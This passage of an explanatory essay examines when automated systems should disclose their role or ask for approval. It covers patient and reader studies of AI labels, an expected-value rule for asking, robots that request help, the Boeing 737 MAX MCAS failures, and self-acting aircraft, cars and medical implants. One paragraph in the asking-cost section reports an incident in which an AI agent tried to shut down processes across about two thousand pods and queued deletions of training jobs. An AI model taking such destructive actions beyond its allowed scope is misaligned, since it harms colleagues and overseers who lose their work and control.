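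Patients in a study at Duke University reacted much more mildly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of the health system's patient advisory committee in late 2023. The members read replies, each written by a doctor or a language model, to imaginary questions about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers varied the label independently of who wrote the reply, so a doctor's reply might carry an AI label.

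On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher when AI had written the reply than when a doctor had. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. The label's effect did not detectably differ between AI and human replies, so an AI reply labelled as such should score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor (0.30 − 0.09). In Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025), one of the researchers said that disclosure "won't alienate patients". However, the respondents were volunteers, and about four in five of those whose education was known had a degree.

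The two sets of results are compatible, because satisfaction with a message differs from trust in its sender. Other research is mixed. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found that disclosure generally made 261 participants think less of an author. But *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment with research abstracts in which a missing disclosure led readers to speculate about who had written the text, while a disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust.

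Most of this research concerns writing and creative work. The grading experiment comes closest to a high-stakes decision, but a student with a disappointing grade can usually ask the professor about it. Someone whose insurer has stopped paying may care less about who wrote the letter than about whether anyone will reconsider the decision.

### Whether lost trust is a reason for silence

Critics conclude that disclosure reduces trust and has little benefit. Few people appeal, and many never see the notice. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that merely mentioning AI will mean little to patients and that a technical explanation may overwhelm them.

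The critics' best evidence is of harm to the people who are told, rather than to the operator. In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) showed public health messages to 1,500 people. Those who were told at the start that AI had produced the message retained 17% less of the information. If a message explains when to go to hospital, disclosing that AI produced it could leave some readers less safe.

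Defenders reply that a fall in trust is bad only if the trust was deserved. If a professor's software grades badly, students are right to trust its grades less. The experiments kept the quality of the work constant and varied only what people knew about it, so they cannot show whether disclosure brought trust closer to the level the work deserved.

Trust is also a poor reason to stay silent if it depends on people not knowing that AI was used. In the Duke study, unlabelled replies scored about the same as those labelled as human, which suggests that patients assumed a person had written them. A hospital that says nothing benefits from that false belief only as long as patients don't find out. Schilke and Reimann themselves say in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may be the better policy, because being found out reduces trust more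 than disclosing does. But this gives an operator no reason to disclose if it is confident that nobody will find out.

If disclosure is owed whatever its effects, it is owed even when the person would never discover that something was withheld. Cavalier and colleagues cite several scholars who base the duty on respect for patients' autonomy and hold that it applies even if disclosure makes patients less satisfied. They add that hiding relevant facts would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. A refused borrower might spend a weekend writing to the loan officer to show that she is reliable, when no officer read her application. Even if the bank would have refused her anyway, it let her act on a false belief that one sentence could have corrected.

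This argument is persuasive when software plays a substantial part in a decision about someone. The measured drawbacks of a short label are modest, and the person has an obvious interest in knowing who or what decided. The argument is weaker for a general health leaflet, which involves no decision about its readers, who may learn less from it if it carries a label. It also doesn't settle how much to say. Silence disrespects people's judgement, but a long technical notice can be equally disrespectful because it wastes their time.

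When critics object that people don't use notices, defenders answer that many notices are unusable. The students in New York clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit. Those who found an audit mostly saw tables with little explanation. The law also doesn't generally require employers to offer a human alternative, so an applicant who dislikes the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying. Low use of these notices is therefore weak evidence about whether people would use a notice that let them act on it.

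### What to say, and when

The evidence on timing favours telling people early. In Long's experiment, disclosing the use of AI at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. When people learned about the AI afterwards, they trusted the source much less and considered it less transparent.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notices about AI in news articles with 40 readers. Only the detailed notices reduced trust, but readers said they preferred detail or the option to ask for it. A short notice with a link to more information could satisfy both preferences. The experiment was small, and a news reader needs less detail than someone who must decide within days whether to appeal.

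The wording people prefer is a less reliable guide. When Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 people to rank five statements, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." People may find this reassuring because it is vague. If the doctor only glanced at the draft before sending it, the sentence would be misleading.

*Null Compliance* concludes from earlier research that people must be able to find a notice, understand it and act on it. It also warns that well-meant notices can backfire, citing a study in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Regulators should therefore test a notice before requiring it, and measure whether it corrects wrong decisions as well as how people feel about it.

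Medicare Advantage would be a good place for such a trial. Insurers could randomly assign patients to one of four versions of the refusal letter:

| | Usual instructions for appealing | Facts used, with a ready-made appeal form |
|---|---|---|
| **Software not mentioned** | Version A | Version B |
| **Software's role explained** | Version C | Version D |

Versions B and D of the letter would include a form listing the diagnosis, living situation and other facts behind the refusal, so that the patient or doctor could correct any mistakes and return it. Independent doctors would then review a random sample of refusals from each group, including those that nobody appealed, to see how many wrong refusals each version had helped to correct.

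The trial would need about 2,800 patients for each version, or 11,200 in total, to reliably detect a rise in the appeal rate from 11.5% to 14%. Insurers refuse about that many requests in a day. Comparing the numbers of corrected errors would take longer, mainly because doctors would have to read the files.

If version C leads to more corrected errors than version A, knowing about the software helps people even without an easier way to appeal. If B and D lead to equally many corrections, and more than A and C, the practical benefit comes from the facts and the form, and the case for mentioning the software rests mainly on respect. If appeals rise but corrected errors do not, the letters have only created work for patients and doctors.

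## When asking is worth its cost

Asking the user is useful only if the answer might change what happens, but it takes up the user's time either way. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the benefit against the interruption by comparing the average value of each option's possible outcomes, called its expected value. The system estimates how likely the user is to want an action, how much good or harm the action could do, and how disruptive a question would be. It then acts, asks or does nothing, whichever has the highest expected value.

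### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes an early method for determining when everyday software should ask the user before acting. His program, LookOut, worked with Outlook email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want a calendar entry. It drafted an appointment if the probability was high, asked first if it was in the middle range, and did nothing if it was low.

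The two cut-offs between these responses depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the cut-off for acting should be higher. Missing a wanted appointment is worse for someone in a hurry, so the cut-off should be lower. Users could also set both cut-offs themselves. If a user ignored its question, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew, treating silence as a no.

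### The calculation

A simple version needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the person would approve of the action;
- b, the benefit of an action the person wants;
- h, the harm of an action the person does not want;
- c, the cost of asking;
- r, the chance that the person stops an unwanted action when asked.

Suppose that people always approve actions they want, and that doing nothing is worth zero.

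| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act | pb − (1 − p)h |
| Ask | pb − (1 − p)(1 − r)h − c |

The term pb appears in both of the last two rows because a wanted action goes ahead either way. Asking reduces the expected harm, since the person stops a share r of the unwanted actions. Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking leaves r(1 − p)h − c, so asking beats acting when

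r(1 − p)h > c

The harm that the question can be expected to prevent must exceed the cost of asking it.

Suppose a shopping agent estimates a 99% chance that its user wants a purchase, and answering a question takes attention worth 50 cents to the user. If the user always catches an unwanted purchase when asked (r = 1), asking is worthwhile when 0.01h exceeds $0.50, so the harm from an unwanted purchase, h, must exceed $50. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the user catches unwanted purchases at that rate (r = 0.136), 0.00136h must exceed $0.50, so h must exceed about $368.

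Acting without asking can still be worse for a careless user than doing nothing. If a wanted purchase is worth $20, this is true once the possible harm, h, exceeds $1,980 (0.99 × 20 / 0.01). The agent can still propose the purchase at any level of possible harm if the user catches every mistake. But asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes raises the limit only to about $2,234, above which the agent should do nothing.

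The next table shows the best option for different values of p, with the harm fixed at $100. The benefit is still $20, and asking still costs 50 cents.

| Unwanted purchases the user stops | Do nothing if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 99.5% | above 99.5% |
| 13.6% | below 82% | 82% to 96% | above 96% |
| 5% | below 83% | 83% to 90% | above 90% |

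Anthropic's testers achieved the 5% rate after 50 or more requests. If r fell below 3%, asking would never be the best option in this example. If answering many questions lowers r, each question also makes later ones less useful, and a full estimate of c should include that effect.

The simple version also leaves out wrong refusals, which were common in the browser game about agent commands. If our shopper wrongly refuses 5% of wanted purchases, asking costs another 99 cents on average (0.05 × 0.99 × 20). That is almost twice the cost of the question, and it raises the threshold from $50 to $149.

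### Putting a price on an interruption

The 50 cents is invented, but researchers have tried to measure the real cost of interrupting someone. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how much they would pay to avoid different interruptions in different situations. Their software then estimated the person's situation from the calendar, computer activity, a microphone and a camera, though some people would mind the camera more than being asked a question. Someone might pay $2 to avoid an alert while concentrating and 20 cents at other times. If the software estimates a 70% chance that the person is concentrating, the expected cost is $1.46 (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.2), and the shopper's $50 threshold rises to $146.

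Agents can also ask open questions, such as which of several flights the user prefers. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model predict the possible answers to each question and how much each answer would improve the final choice. The agent asks the most valuable question, and stops when no question would improve the choice enough to justify asking it. It would not ask whether the user prefers an aisle or window seat when only one seat is left, because the answer could not change the choice.

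Dong and colleagues tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of those alternatives asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, without accounting for how much more a wrong diagnosis matters than a wrong guess about an animal.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may be better to act first if the user can easily correct a mistake. In the formula, easy correction means a low h. An agent can therefore draft an email without asking, but it may need to ask before sending it, because a sent email is hard to correct.

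### Why a defibrillator cannot ask

Waiting for an answer can cost far more than the interruption. Horvitz and Rutledge, in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, suggest measuring delay in emergency medicine in micromorts per second, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. *Time-Critical Reasoning* distinguishes urgent situations, where the cost grows with every moment, from deadlines, where waiting costs almost nothing until a certain point. If a fare expires at midnight, an agent can ask at six o'clock and wait. If d is the expected loss from delay, asking beats acting when

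r(1 − p)h > c + d

For a cardiac arrest, d is very large. According to *LDIAED*, a paper on software for external defibrillators, survival is as high as 90% if the shock comes within a minute of collapse and about 50% at five minutes. Survival therefore falls by 40 percentage points in roughly four minutes, or about 1,700 micromorts per second. At that rate, waiting 20 seconds for an answer would add about 3.3 percentage points to the risk of death. The first seconds may add less risk than this average because, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after the circulation stops.

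An implanted defibrillator already needs some of that time to detect the rhythm and charge. *Post-induction residual time* (Lopez, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which doctors deliberately started a dangerous rhythm, and the whole episode lasted 21.6 seconds. Natural episodes in the study's ten patients were about three seconds shorter on average.

Even if waiting did no harm, an unconscious patient could not stop an unwanted shock. This makes r zero, so the left side of the formula is zero and asking can never beat acting. The patient cannot approve a wanted shock either, so a device that waited for approval would do nothing, and the patient would probably die. *Tachycardia with a shock* (Nirthanakumaran, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports the case of a 43-year-old woman who fainted and hit her head in two episodes, each of which her implant ended with a single shock.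 Patients therefore have to choose the setting in advance, as in Jane's case.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot has to estimate how likely its next action is to be right. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the robot cannot rely on a model's confidence alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that checks a model's confidence against its past performance.

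Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model scores each option.
3. KnowNo drops every option that scores below a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

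The cut-off comes from practice situations, typically 400, where the researchers know the right option. For a target of 85%, they set the cut-off low enough that the right option passes it in at least 85% of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even with a model whose confidence is unreliable, because such a model gets a lower cut-off and asks for help more often. In the kitchen tasks, the robot's usual model asked for help 67% of the time. GPT-3.5 also met the target but would have asked 86% of the time. A simpler method of deciding when to ask needed help 81% of the time for the same share of correct plans.

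Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. If they answer wrongly one time in ten, a robot that asks in 67% of tasks will get nearly 7% of all tasks wrong from those mistakes alone. The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the practice ones.

Later work deals with robots that may understand a request but be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates not knowing what the user wants from not being able to do it, because the two problems call for different kinds of help. If the user says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the robot can ask which hand that is. If it cannot fit the block into the hole, a human has to take over the controls, which is much more work. In a task with a cup and two bins, human help took up 6% of the robot's steps under this method, compared with 10% when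 people watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed.

Conformal prediction alone also seems less suited to long sequences of small movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) got better results by tracking how a robot's uncertainty changes over time.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) let the user set a maximum failure rate instead of assigning a penalty to failure. Their method looks for the way to stay within that limit with the fewest requests for help. A predictor estimates how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the researchers test many candidates on practice tasks, discard those without convincing evidence that the failure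 rate is low enough, and keep the one that leads to the fewest requests.

Researchers tested three robot models on four sets of simulated tasks and met the target in 11 of the 12 combinations. One model's average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when it could ask an "expert" for help. When it asked as often but at random moments, it reached only 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right times. But this model asked for help at 49% of its decision points, and the "expert" was another trained program. A person who had to answer at about half the steps would probably stop paying attention.

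### Who supplies the numbers

Suppose an unwanted action would do $1,000 of harm, and the user would catch every mistake if asked. If an agent calculates a 99.99% chance that the user wants the action, the expected benefit of asking is only 10 cents, so it acts without asking. If the true chance is 95%, asking would have prevented $50 of harm on average. Yuan and colleagues found that the AI models that check a robot's plans are often overconfident when instructions are ambiguous. Dong and colleagues' method is open to the same error because it relies on the language model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

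Learning from users' answers may not correct this. If 1% of an agent's requests are unwanted and users refuse 13.6% of those, they refuse only about 14 requests in 10,000. An agent that treated every approval as proof that the user wanted the action would estimate that it was right 99.86% of the time, and would ask even less often. The agent's developer also influences the other numbers, and a company whose users complain about constant questions has a reason to set c high.

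A mistake may also harm someone the agent never asks. Anthropic describes an incident in which its agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress. In a case like this, a mistake might cost the user $20 and colleagues $2,000. With p at 99% and r at 1, a question prevents on average 20 cents of harm to the user but $20.20 in total, so whether the agent asks depends on whose losses it counts.

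The calculation should count everyone's losses. Even then, the user has less reason to read carefully when other people would bear the loss, so r may be low. The agent's p may also describe the wrong person, such as the bank employee who confirms a refusal rather than the applicant who is refused.

### Weighing approval or respecting it

Some people object to the whole calculation because they consider approval a right. Suppose a surgeon, partway through an operation, is 99% sure that the patient would agree to an extra procedure that can safely wait. An unwanted procedure would do $10,000 of harm, and stopping to ask would cost $200. Asking would prevent only $100 of expected harm, so by this calculation the surgeon should go ahead without asking, which most people would find unacceptable.

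The calculation counts h, the harm of unwanted surgery, only if the patient would have refused. On the rights view, the surgeon also wrongs a patient who would have agreed, by making a decision that belonged to the patient. A defender of the calculation can reply that $10,000 is far too low for h, and at $1 million asking is clearly worth $200, but raising h still leaves out the wrong to a patient who would have agreed.

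The calculation could include this wrong as a separate term, w, so that asking is better than acting when r(1 − p)h + w > c. This represents the objection better, but a high enough c would still outweigh w, and someone would have to choose the value of w. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* observed that medical learning does not determine how much doctors choose to tell patients about risks. They thought differences in practice could reflect how much respect doctors believe they owe their patients. Similarly, being good at estimating p gives engineers no special authority to choose w.

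Supporters of weighing the benefits of asking against its burdens have a better reply. They argue that a right to approve every step would have little value because of approval fatigue. This is a convincing argument against asking about everything, but it does not justify a surgeon skipping the one question that matters.

### Approval as a constraint

A system can combine the two positions by using the calculation for most decisions and a fixed rule for some. A law, a hospital or the user would list the protected decisions, such as surgery, large irreversible payments and the release of health data. The system must get approval before acting on any of these, however high p is, so the surgeon's $200 no longer matters. For all other decisions, it picks the option with the highest expected value.

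The rule also has to limit when the system may do nothing. Nadine Montgomery's doctor was at fault for not telling her about an option. A system would make the same mistake if it left out an option because asking seemed too burdensome. For protected decisions, it should therefore present the option even if the calculation favours doing nothing.

Some software already has fixed limits. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, which its automatic check is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead caps the number of questions an agent may ask. An agent could reach this cap just before a protected decision, so questions about protected decisions should not count towards it.

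A constraint can also limit the chance that an unwanted action goes ahead. Even if the system always asks, that chance is (1 − p)(1 − r), or about 0.86% with p at 0.99 and r at 0.136. To reduce it to 0.1%, people would have to stop at least 90% of unwanted actions. A duty to ask is easier to enforce, because an auditor can check the records to see whether the system asked, while measuring r takes an experiment. But an operator could fulfil that duty with a request that nobody reads, so the most important decisions need both a duty to ask and a limit on unwanted actions.

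Neither limit works as it stands for someone who is unconscious or has half a second to respond. The rule for protected decisions therefore needs an exception for these cases, with its own conditions on what the system may do.

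## What can replace approval when there is no time to ask

A car about to hit a pedestrian or an aircraft about to stall needs a response before anyone could read and answer a request for approval. Other measures then have to replace approval. Operators can explain the system and train people beforehand, let them choose its settings in advance, give them a way to override it, and report afterwards what it did. These measures depend on one another, since people can't override a system they don't know about. On the Boeing 737 MAX, most of these measures failed, as did the automated system itself.

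### What MCAS did

According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing chose in 2011 to fit larger engines to its existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, their thrust could push it higher and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

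Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

At first MCAS could act only at higher speeds and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* attributes this to a single mistake in the code. MCAS should have reset only after the angle of attack had fallen,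 but the pilot's correction also reset it.

Boeing had already built a safer version for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

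On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove the system from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

The committee also found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about a Boeing pilot's slow response in a 2012 simulator test, though six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 mention it. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment assumed a response within four seconds.

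Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS and had described it as new. It did describe the system to Southwest Airlines in 2014, but the information did not reach the airline's pilots. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the shorter manual by saying that pilots should get the information they need to fly the aircraft and no more than is useful. That rule is sensible for most aircraft software, but it is a poor reason to leave out software that can push the nose down while the pilots are trying to raise it.

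### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power.

The next crew therefore did not know the one fact that might have saved them. On their flight on 29 October, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

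Boeing's bulletin of 6 November and the FAA's emergency directive a day later told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor, but neither named MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had cut the power to the stabiliser but could not move it by hand, and the flight data suggest that the crew then switched the power back on.

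### Which failures were failures of disclosure

Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after the changes listed in the last column.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Design | The software compares both sensors |
| MCAS could act again after each correction | Design | One activation per event |
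| Repeated activations could overpower the control column | Design | Smaller movements, which the column can counter |
| Manuals and training left MCAS out | Disclosure to pilots | Training on MCAS, partly in a simulator |
| The FAA did not hear about the ten-second response | Disclosure to the regulator | Regulators evaluated the new version with airline pilots of varied experience |
| An alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on over 80% of the aircraft | Design, then disclosure: Boeing knew in 2017 but told airlines only after the first crash | A working alert |

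Under the technical terms quoted in Aviation Today (2020), MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set time. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) adds that the simulator sessions must prepare pilots for MCAS failures.

The design changes alone would probably have prevented both crashes, because the disagreement between the sensors would have switched MCAS off. It is less certain that disclosure alone would have. The airlines had known the system's name for four months when the Ethiopian crew lost control. But a message to airlines is a weak form of disclosure, and the captain had reportedly never trained in the airline's MAX simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms a faulty sensor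 sets off at once.

Disclosure could have done more good years earlier, because people who know about a system can object to a bad design while there is still time to change it. A panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA's engineers would probably have demanded a separate review if they had fully understood MCAS, and that this review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

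The MCAS case doesn't show that software should always ask before acting. A pilot close to a stall needs help at once, and another question in a cockpit full of alarms would have been unwelcome. It is also unclear whether passengers should have been told about MCAS. They could not judge a sensor and relied on the pilots and the FAA to do so, but Boeing had left both without facts they needed.

### Aircraft that take over openly

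The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from crashing into the ground. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant. Pilots know the system is there and can override it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because of the system.

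AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also says that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98). These numbers come from the system's developers, and a full assessment would also count the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

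Waiting until the last instant partly replaces asking, because a pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then. A pilot who hasn't pulled up is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and would almost certainly want the system to do it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it acted several seconds earlier, it would interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots would have a reason to switch it off.

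Small aircraft can carry an emergency system that chooses an airport and lands there by itself. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the first real use of Garmin's version, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the operator's chief executive said the system activated by itself when the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. The system landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

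Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports that both pilots were conscious and capable throughout, correcting early reports that suggested otherwise. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The landing was therefore close to level 6 of the 1978 scale, with two trained people who could have intervened. It is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

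Passengers have a practical reason to know about Autoland, because they can start it with a button if the pilot collapses. A briefing before take-off is enough. Autoland also sends radio messages to controllers and other pilots, which protects people who never agreed to its use. On this flight, Autoland reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The message would have been more accurate if it had included only what the system had measured, such as the loss of cabin pressure.

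### Cars that brake for people outside them

At 40 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before touching the brake. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule that would require automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system must apply the brakes at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision with a pedestrian or the vehicle ahead is imminent. The deadline is September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration have made it uncertain when the rule will take effect and in what form.

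Many cars already have automatic emergency braking. Owners can read about it in the manual and can often choose how early a warning sounds. UN rules used in Europe also require that drivers be able to interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard.

The pedestrian gets no information and has no settings to choose. This matters less with braking than with swerving, because braking rarely moves the danger to someone new. The main exception is the driver behind, who may hit a car that brakes for no reason. Pedestrians and other drivers could take part only by commenting on the standard NHTSA proposed in 2023. A trade association for car parts sent extensive comments. Any pedestrian could have commented too, but few follow proposed vehicle standards.

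### Implants and pumps that adjust themselves

Deep brain stimulation eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through wires in the brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative explains in *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* that the usual implant delivers constant stimulation. In February 2025 the FDA approved a Medtronic system that adjusts the stimulation in real time according to the patient's brain activity (Medtronic, 2025). NeuroNews International's *Medtronic earns US FDA approval of “world’s first” adaptive DBS system* reports that patients should need to adjust the stimulation by hand less often.

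The FDA's approval of adaptive deep brain stimulation rested on a trial with 68 people who already had brain stimulation, according to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025). They knew what stimulation felt like, so their consent was better informed than a new patient's can be. The trial was also single-blind, which usually means participants don't know which treatment they are getting at a given time. If so, they would have agreed to this in advance.

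Doctors set the limits within which the stimulation may vary, and can let patients switch between stored programmes. A patient's override is less reliable than a pilot's, because brain stimulation can make people impulsive or change their mood. Someone whose judgement the device has altered may see no reason to turn it down. It is therefore important to keep a record of the changes, which the doctor and perhaps a relative chosen by the patient can review.

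Wearable automated insulin pumps adjust doses without asking, more to avoid tiring users with requests than because the decisions are urgent. A typical pump gets a new glucose reading every five minutes and changes the dose accordingly. Insulin works slowly enough that the pump could often wait for an answer, but it would have to ask up to 288 times a day, including at night. Users usually tell the pump about meals, can choose a glucose target on some models, and can return to manual dosing. They can also look up every dose afterwards, so they know much more about the pump's decisions than an airline passenger knows about the aircraft's.

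### When each view would accept silent action

Supporters of explicit approval could accept a system that acts without telling or asking the person at the time if it meets the terms Millar set for defibrillators, where the patient chooses the setting and can change it later. A brain implant can meet these terms. Airline passengers don't approve anything so specific, but they arguably leave such decisions to the pilot when they board. That argument fails if the pilot doesn't know the software exists.

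On the professional view, the expert in charge may decide what passengers or patients need to be told, but must know the system well enough to take responsibility for it. Failing to tell pilots about MCAS was therefore as wrong on this view as on any of the others.

No one can appeal against an aircraft's dive while it is happening. Supporters of notice and appeal would instead require an automatic record, a prompt report to those affected, and someone with the power to change the system. The report also has to reach the next people at risk. The Lion Air captain's log entry reached the next crew but left out the fact they most needed.

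Those who favour advance permission would accept a system acting silently within fixed limits that the person knew about. Permission for software to move a stabiliser by 0.6 degrees does not cover moving it by 2.5 degrees, so a change of this size needs a new agreement. The limit must also apply to the total effect, since MCAS could stay within its limit each time it activated and still bring the aircraft down.

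Pedestrians and other third parties can give approval only collectively. This requires a regulator that has seen the manufacturer's bad test results as well as the good ones and keeps checking after the product goes on sale. The FAA certified the MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing, and it had not heard about the ten-second response.

The views still conflict over who may switch a system off. A patient who finds adaptive stimulation unpleasant should be able to return to constant stimulation, because the treatment is for their benefit. A driver who finds automatic braking annoying has a weaker claim to turn it off, because pedestrians would bear much of the risk.
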